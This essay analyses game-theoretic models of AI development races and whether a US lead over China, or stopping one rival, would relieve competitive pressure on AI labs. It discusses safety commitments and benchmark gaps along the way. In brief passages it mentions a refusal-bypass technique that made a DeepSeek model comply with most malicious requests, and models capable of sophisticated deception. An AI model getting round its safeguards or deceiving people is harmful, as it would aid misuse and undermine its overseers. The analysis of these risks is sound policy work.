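Game theorists study races by reducing them to a few equations and working out what each competitor would do in its own interest. Their models can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do, because nobody can measure most of the quantities in them. The models are more useful for testing arguments. If someone claims that stopping one developer would let the others slow down, a model can show what else would have to be true for the claim to hold.

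### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

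A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if another team wins with a working AI, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever causes it. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and Alder leads Birch by a gap of Δ. If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If Birch lets Alder win, it gets (1 − e) × s. Birch therefore accepts second place as long as

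(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

Alder wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. This matches the paper's rule. Teams further back have no effect, because they would have to cut their safety even more than Birch to win.

Let the enmity be 1, and give Alder a capability of 3.0, Birch 2.9 and Cedar 2.7.

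| Who stops | Leader's gap | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| Cedar | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| Birch | 0.3 | 30% | 70% |
| Alder | 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| Birch and Cedar | No rival left | 100% | 0% |

Stopping Cedar does not lower the risk, and stopping Birch lowers it only to 70%, because Cedar remains. An estimate that left out Cedar would put the risk after stopping Birch at zero.

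The single-rival assumption does hold in this model if the gap to the next rival is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.3, Alder could choose complete safety once Birch had stopped.

A more realistic defence of the assumption is that companies mind losing to some rivals more than to others. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but the derivation also works with different ones. The smallest value of Δ ÷ e among Alder's rivals then limits its safety. Suppose Birch is a foreign adversary with an enmity of 1, and Cedar is a domestic competitor with an enmity of 0.3. Birch limits Alder's safety to 10%, and if Birch stops, the risk falls from 90% to zero. But if Cedar's capability were 2.95, stopping Birch would raise Alder's safety only to 17%. Anyone who thinks a lead over China would remove the pressure on American companies must therefore believe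 that those companies don't much mind losing to one another, or that one of them is well ahead.

### More teams, and more knowledge

To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. They compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these disaster risks:

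| Number of teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε ÷ µ. Winning gives it a payoff s × e higher than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about s × e × ε ÷ µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε ÷ n. These effects balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n). Doubling the number of teams therefore halves their safety level, unless it was already at the maximum.

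When every team has full information, extra teams increase the danger because they make a close race more likely. The average gap between the top two teams is µ ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of teams. If µ is 2, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to three cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.7%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against two opponents than against one.

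More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no special reason to take risks. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety because they are unlikely to win otherwise. In a two-team race with e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 25% safety, while a team with 1.5 chooses 75%. A very unsafe team can then win only if every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the race is also dangerous when two strong teams have similar capabilities.

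The claim in the paper's abstract that more information increases danger is too strong. When enmity (e) is low and skill matters little (low µ), making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

### When luck plays a part

In Armstrong's model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

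e^(m × k₁) ÷ [e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)]

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the gap divided by enmity. This matches the rule derived above and is a useful check on it.

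Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends partly on how much luck affects who wins. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At lower values, cutting safety adds too little to a state's chance of winning, even in a close race, and states that can see they are far behind compete less. As m falls and the race becomes less decisive, risk falls in both cases, but it falls faster when information is public.

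They illustrate this with four historical examples. During the missile gap, Soviet leaders might have prevented the American build-up by revealing how few missiles they had. But the launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration in a much closer race, made the Americans speed up. The examples fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because there are only four and they were chosen to illustrate it.

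Their advice about hype is easier to apply. If officials believe that a lead of a few months will be decisive, they will accept more danger to get it. Overestimating m can therefore be as harmful as overestimating the rival.

### The frustrated laggard

In Armstrong's model, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a gap can also make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer one, or wait until it understands the technology better. A failed attempt may do nothing or cause a disaster for both states.

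A state that is far behind usually waits, because gambling would give it little chance of winning. But it gambles if it is strongly averse to losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of success. Catching up would make it more careful, because more knowledge would let it get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also act early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

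A third developer complicates the advice to stop the runner-up. If Alder and Birch are level and Cedar is some way behind, stopping Birch gives Alder a clear lead but leaves a frustrated Cedar as the only challenger. Stafford and colleagues extended the model to three states and found that two leaders and one laggard could be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader with two laggards. This happened when enmity and the weaker technology's chance of success were both moderate.

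Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back when each use of their most powerful technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, they always use it. A discovery that cut the danger of each use from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk. Larger improvements avoid this problem. When there are several equilibria, these results describe the least dangerous one, so real states could do worse.

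### Developers that can respond to one another

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't react to what the others do. Real companies can react, and some say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one.

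*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms. Each firm earns more as its technology improves and less as its rival's does. A firm can stop developing at any time and keep earning from what it has built, but it can't start again. As long as either firm keeps developing, the more advanced technology may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

A firm whose rival has stopped should continue only while development increases its profits faster than it adds risk. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3%, the firm would continue at a 2% chance of disaster but stop at 4%. Once both firms reach the point where neither would continue alone, Alder can stop, knowing that Birch will see this and stop too. Competition may still carry them further than a monopolist would go, but not past this point. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument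 extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops leaves fewer still developing, until the last has no reason to continue.

That only works if firms notice a stop quickly and trust one another to respond sensibly. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain. Faster news stops the race, but each firm would rather stop second. If each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, low trust makes racing the only equilibrium. Better monitoring can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

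Trust is probably harder to maintain with several rivals because a firm would have to trust all of them, but the paper's results about trust cover only two firms.

Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow development prompted a second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), that lets firms slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full-speed development. The firms face no danger while the leader stays within what safety research can handle, and a shared danger whenever it goes further. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold development to the pace of safety research without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

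The firms give up some growth if they slow development to match the pace of safety research. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half their full speed. Pacing then gives them 5% growth. Both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a disaster risk above roughly 5% a year, though each must also resist the temptation to get ahead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as development.

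A firm is more tempted to race if it can develop a system internally for months before its rival learns of it, because it can build a larger lead before the rival reacts. Internal systems such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company disclosed in August, could make competitors doubt a promise to slow down.

Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival has slowed down and then do the same, which is why secrecy is harmful in their model and helpful in Armstrong's. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help when developers can respond with restraint, and more likely to hurt when each has to make one final decision about a close race.

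### Several labs competing for one prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among any number of firms, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's total resources goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off when somebody reaches AGI.

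Firms join the race because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, that firms may as well take part and hope to win. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving them more resources can make them safer as well as faster, but above that number it increases the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms.

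In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between three labs, starting from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

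If a common rule set the share that was best for the labs as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. Racing labs go faster partly because each counts only the part of the damage that it would bear itself, and partly because speed improves its chance of winning the prize. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44%. Stopping one lab would leave the other two competing for the prize.

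These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model assumes the speed of the race rather than predicting it. The common rule is also much more drastic than "slower" suggests. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because the labs' computing power keeps doubling every six months. Under Gan's formula, a 69-month period requires labs to cut the share from 50% to about 0.06%, which is close to a ban on capability research.

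Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the labs therefore race as fast as before, because each gains just as much from speeding up. The accord could still make the race safer. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, still far above 4.1%.

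The economists disagree about what one careful company can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and their response depends on how the prize works. Both results are less pessimistic than Armstrong's model, in which a leader that unilaterally became safer in a close race would lose to the runner-up.

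*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology that they will later use against one another. In any equilibrium where they don't choose at random, they all adopt the same restrictions, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine whether a given level can last. Holding back any other player would therefore not make stricter restrictions sustainable. In Armstrong's model, the rival to worry about is the nearest one, which may not be the most reckless.

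### Does a bigger disaster make racers more careful?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that in a two-player, winner-takes-all race, making the possible disaster worse gives developers no more reason to slow down. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. A player that deploys first expects 80 − 200, or −120. A player that waits while its rival deploys expects −200. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. If each player stood to lose 10,000, deploying first would still be better by 80, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever player deploys.

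Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss, and shows that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan also expects minor AI disasters to have little effect on the race, because the prize would remain.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will deploy regardless. Fudenberg and Koh also assume a shared disaster in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but in their model a high enough risk rules out racing, because a firm that slows down can lead its rival to do the same. Tan makes a similar point about an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. The players in that earlier model decide whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one. So it matters a great deal whether developers believe their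 rivals' progress is inevitable.

The harm from a disaster also cancels out only if a disaster is equally likely whichever company deploys. If Alder's system had a 10% chance of causing one and Birch's had a 20% chance, a worse disaster would give Alder more reason to hurry and Birch more reason to hold back. Each company has an incentive to believe that its own system is the safer one.

### Which assumptions matter

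All these models simplify, but not in the same places.

| Model | Players | Can they react during the race? | What they compete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | No | Being first |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two | No | Being first, with some luck |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two, extended to more | Yes | Being first to succeed |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Two, with one result for more | Yes, by stopping | Continuing profits |
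| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two | Yes | Continuing profits |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | No | Being first |
| Gan | Any number | No | A commercial prize |
| Tan | Two | Yes, by deploying | Everything |

A model with only two players can't test the single-rival assumption, because stopping one of them leaves nobody else to race. The same limit applies to *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper about the United States and China. In the simplest version of its model, the two governments sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Such a model may describe relations between the governments well, but it leaves out rivalry between companies in the same country, such as OpenAI and Google.

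The size of the prize has a strong effect in every model that varies it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to Armstrong's model a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing matter less. If firms pledge half the prize and think a successful AI whose profits go to those causes is 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the three-team example, Alder's safety rises from 10% to 16%, or to 48% if Birch also stops. Sharing the prize therefore reduces the pressure from every rival at once. Bova and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the winner may become powerful enough to break its promise.

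Assuming a single finish line is reasonable if the first AGI gives its owner lasting control, but it is a poor assumption for most commercial competition, where companies overtake one another every few months. It also hides the danger posed by the losers. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well and found that both states then took less care, because each received less of the benefit of its own precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, the states' safety falls by 45% if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, unless it was already capped at the maximum. The assumption fails completely for misuse, because a ransomware gang can use tools from developers that didn't finish first.

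The assumption that the risk is known is harder to defend, because Anthropic's own estimate for new biological weapons has a 400-fold range. If companies follow the stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* but disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one will stop last. Companies may also learn from their rivals, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's failures. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies sometimes deploy too late, because each waits to see what happens to its rivals' systems. A large advantage from going first pushes them to deploy sooner, especially when their technologies are similar.

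Many AI harms also fall mainly on the company responsible, through lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop. Stafford and colleagues repeated their analysis with a disaster that hurts only the state that causes it. Their two main findings still held, since a state may still gamble to avoid losing, but the leader no longer had a reason to act early to prevent a rival's accident. In Tan's model, making each player privately liable for twice the cost of the disaster is enough to stop the reckless deployments, but nobody could collect that penalty after an extinction. Tan replies that developers can't tell beforehand how bad a failure will be, so fear of being punished for a smaller failure would still make them careful. That is plausible for a company that expects to face a court, but much less so for a government that expects to win control of the world.

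## Whether a lead relieves competitive pressure

A company far ahead of its rivals can spend three more months testing a model and still release it first. In Armstrong's model of an AI race, the leader can take more safety precautions as its gap to the next rival grows. Supporters of a longer American lead over China often expect it to relieve competitive pressure across the whole American industry in the same way. Their argument has four premises: someone can measure the lead, it will last long enough for useful safety work, the leader will use it for that work, and no other rival is close enough to make the leader rush.

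Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the strongest case for such a lead. It describes a good future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and a bad one in which Chinese developers are only a few months behind. In the good future, when American companies make a big advance in 2028, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030.

The paper argues that a neck-and-neck race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that the developers who are behind are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American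 models. If such developers are a year or two behind, defenders have that long to prepare. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In a passage that Qian quotes, he added that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down.

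If the United States is 12 months ahead and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 24 months. The Americans make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down gives them 12 extra months. If they drop to a quarter of their speed, the lead lasts only 16 months, but they still gain 12. A lead of one to two years could therefore provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but a lead of seven months would be too short. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress also slowed because there was less American work to copy.

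### A country's lead and a company's lead

In the good future the paper describes, a small number of companies share the frontier, and all of them are American. Suppose Alder and Birch are American and Cedar is Chinese. Alder finishes a model one month before Birch and 18 months before Cedar. The United States has an 18-month lead, but if Alder spends three months on extra tests, Birch will release first. Doubling the lead over Cedar would not change that. Anthropic's explanation of why close races discourage caution applies equally to a race between two American companies.

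In Amodei's September plan, a lead over China allows a slowdown, but American companies still have to arrange one. The plan has a separate step in which companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. The assumption of a single rival leaves out this step.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers all competitors, wherever they are. Its appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' progress or safeguards create a commitment for Anthropic. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or one that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

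The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which requires less than the clear evidence needed to trigger it. Delaying also uses up the lead, so a company that is four months ahead can delay for about four months, whether or not its argument is ready by then.

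This situation will probably be rare. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The policy doesn't define "soon". Anthropic might occasionally qualify if it means within two months, but would need a lead larger than the usual American lead over China if it means within a year.

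The second commitment depends on every close competitor having a strong safety case. A long lead over China would help because Chinese developers would no longer be close competitors. In the earlier example, the chance that all five rivals had strong safety cases was only 33%. If two of the five are Chinese and fall far behind, the chance that every remaining close competitor has one rises to 51%. This is because there are fewer companies to check. The remaining three are still as close as before.

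The third situation, in which a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy, should be the most common because it doesn't depend on a highly capable model, but it is also the only one that never requires a delay.

None of the three requires a delay when several companies have highly capable models and at least one company is careless, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic could still choose to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy would have required it to pause if its protections weren't ready.

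### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150 points. These were some of the leading public models in late April 2026:

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
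| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which scored about eight points higher, so one point corresponds to roughly a month of progress. At that rate, OpenAI was less than three months ahead of Google, and Google and Anthropic were about two weeks apart. Each score's confidence interval is more than ten points wide, or about ten months. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, since some of the error may affect every score in the same way. But these scores aren't clear evidence that one American company was well ahead of the others.

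The gap between countries is easier to see. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates vary much more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and apps. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* that K3 had cut the gap to weeks. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it to be at least four months behind and probably six. The government testers also found it well below the leaders on hacking tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models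 may fall behind*.

Some measures express a lead as a difference in performance rather than time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. We can't convert that into months without knowing how fast scores on the same measure were rising. The last few percent of a test can also be the hardest.

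Published error margins explain only a small part of this disagreement. A comment in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of CAISI's tests, quotes a margin of plus or minus 28 points for DeepSeek V4. On CAISI's scale, a 28-point difference changes the odds of solving a task by about 17%, while the 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 changes the odds more than tenfold. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, but the doubts about CAISI's choice of tests remain.

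For misuse, the more important gap is between closed models and ones that anyone can download. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, or about eight points. This seems to conflict with the eight and a half months OpenAI took to gain eight points, probably because a lag in months counts back to the first closed model at the same level and so depends on when the leaders made their biggest jumps. AISI's estimate for hacking alone is similar, at four to seven months. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had given five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

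One developer's lead over another can shrink in months while staying the same in capability. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. At the slower pace, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. At the faster pace, a lead of just over four months gives the same advantage. So the developers of open-weight models may not have gained any ground in capability when their lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. But the shorter lag still gave hospitals and software maintainers less time to prepare before new capabilities reached open-weight models.

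All these comparisons leave out systems that companies keep to themselves. Suppose Alder finishes a model in February and releases it in June, while Birch finishes an equally good one in April and releases it immediately. Public tests would show Birch two months ahead, although Alder was actually two months ahead. As companies become more cautious about releases, people can learn less about the lead from public models.

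### Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic had a lead in early 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The nearest rival was another American company, OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives both companies' results on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI later used to test Kimi K3. A Mythos model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Two equally capable models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that Mythos was better. The Mythos model was also the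 first to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI found that both companies' models were well above its earlier trends.

Chinese developers took longer. Kimi K3 succeeded only once on the network attack, in July, and the Z.ai model that the House committees cited followed in September. Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival therefore lasted a matter of weeks after the announcement, and its lead over a model that anyone could download lasted about five months.

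Anthropic used much of this time for defence, as supporters of the argument would predict. Besides the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found, *2028* reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. If an equally capable model had already been available for download, attackers could have used it to look for the same bugs, and Anthropic would have achieved much less by waiting. This is good evidence that even a short lead can improve safety somewhat.

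Anthropic's delay in giving access to a finished model is weak evidence that a lead relieves competitive pressure, because delaying access is different from slowing development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and the more capable Fable 5 in June. A two-year lead over China would not have delayed GPT-5.5.

The lead may even have increased the pressure on everyone trailing Anthropic. *2028* reports that one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

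He nevertheless thinks a leader does more good than a follower, because competitors copy its safety practices as well as its products. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. But he also says this works to some extent from second place, and thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this weakens the case for staying in front. thezvi adds that a company that races to set a good example encourages others to race too, and thinks Anthropic's example is still far from good enough.

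### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

The United States has already had a lead of the size Anthropic hopes for. *2028* describes a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Epoch AI puts the actual lead at between 4 and 14 months since 2023. American companies still released stronger models throughout that period.

Amodei reasonably replies that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act on their own or deceive anyone in sophisticated ways. Studying them to learn how to control today's systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. What companies did with their lead then may not show what they would do with one now. But it does show that, besides a lead, companies need to believe there is something useful to do with the time.

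For a lead to relieve competitive pressure, governments have to believe in it too. Axios reports that American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, at least until Kimi K3 appeared. That comfort doesn't seem to have made them more willing to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September President Trump said the United States was ahead of China, and that he opposed a slowdown because the country couldn't risk losing its advantage. For someone who reasons this way, a longer lead means having more to lose. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of development.

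*2028* has a similar difficulty. It describes a contest for advantage with no finish line, so the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can relax. It calls for the United States to extend its lead, while Amodei's essays call for American companies to use up some of it.

Slowing down and staying ahead are compatible if the lead is growing. If an advantage in computing power would otherwise add four months to the lead every year, American companies could make four months' less progress each year and stay just as far ahead. Qian gives some reasons to think the present lead is secure. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's plentiful electricity can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips, and Qian doesn't think an American slowdown would change that. If this is right, the United States could slow down a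 little now, without first extending its lead.

Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 suggests that a company can be cautious without a secure lead. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and its control over the model's behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research to make the next one more capable. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic still faced competition.

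The six-week delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and small-scale research continued. But the company had told investors in October that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could in principle check the dates.

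Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for an industry in which the leaders are so close. That is fair if Anthropic is about two months ahead of OpenAI or Google, because the delay would use up most of its lead. But six weeks is still a small fraction of the year or two he thinks would make a large difference, and no single company could delay that long without losing its lead.

The best remaining defence of the argument is that a lead over China could relieve pressure on American companies indirectly, through the law. If officials were less afraid of China, they could require every American company to slow down together, so none would fall behind another by complying. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and companies produced two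 generations a year, American development would slip by four to six months a year, and a seven-month lead would last 14 to 21 months. The actual delay should be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models.

A longer lead would reduce the competitive risk of a law like this. But Congress would still have to pass it, and the president objected in September, when he already believed the United States was ahead.

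## Whether holding back one rival relieves the pressure from the rest

A lead can grow because the developer in front speeds up or because someone slows the developers behind it. The United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their supply of chips, and in September 2026 American companies discussed agreeing to slow down themselves. In either case, the constrained developer may slow down or find a way around the constraint, another developer may take its place, or the unconstrained developers may change their own behaviour.

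Alder, Birch and Cedar, the fictional developers, began with a combined catastrophe risk of 11.5% over three years, and delaying Cedar by a year cut that to 10.0%. If Cedar makes up half of the lost year with smuggled chips, the risk is 10.8%. If a new developer, Dogwood, also wins some of Cedar's customers and adds a 0.5% risk of its own, the total reaches 11.2%, only 0.3 points below where it started. If Alder and Birch then feel safer and each takes a quarter less risk, the total falls to 9.6%. If they instead see a chance to win and each takes a quarter more, it rises to 12.8%. With these numbers, how the two unconstrained developers react matters at least as much as everything that happens to Cedar.

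### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese customers could still buy a modified Nvidia chip, the H800, until the government banned that too in October 2023. They could then buy the H20, which is less efficient for training models.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek said that training R1's underlying model cost only $6 million, and US controls on chip exports to China seemed pointless if a Chinese company could build such a capable model for so little money.

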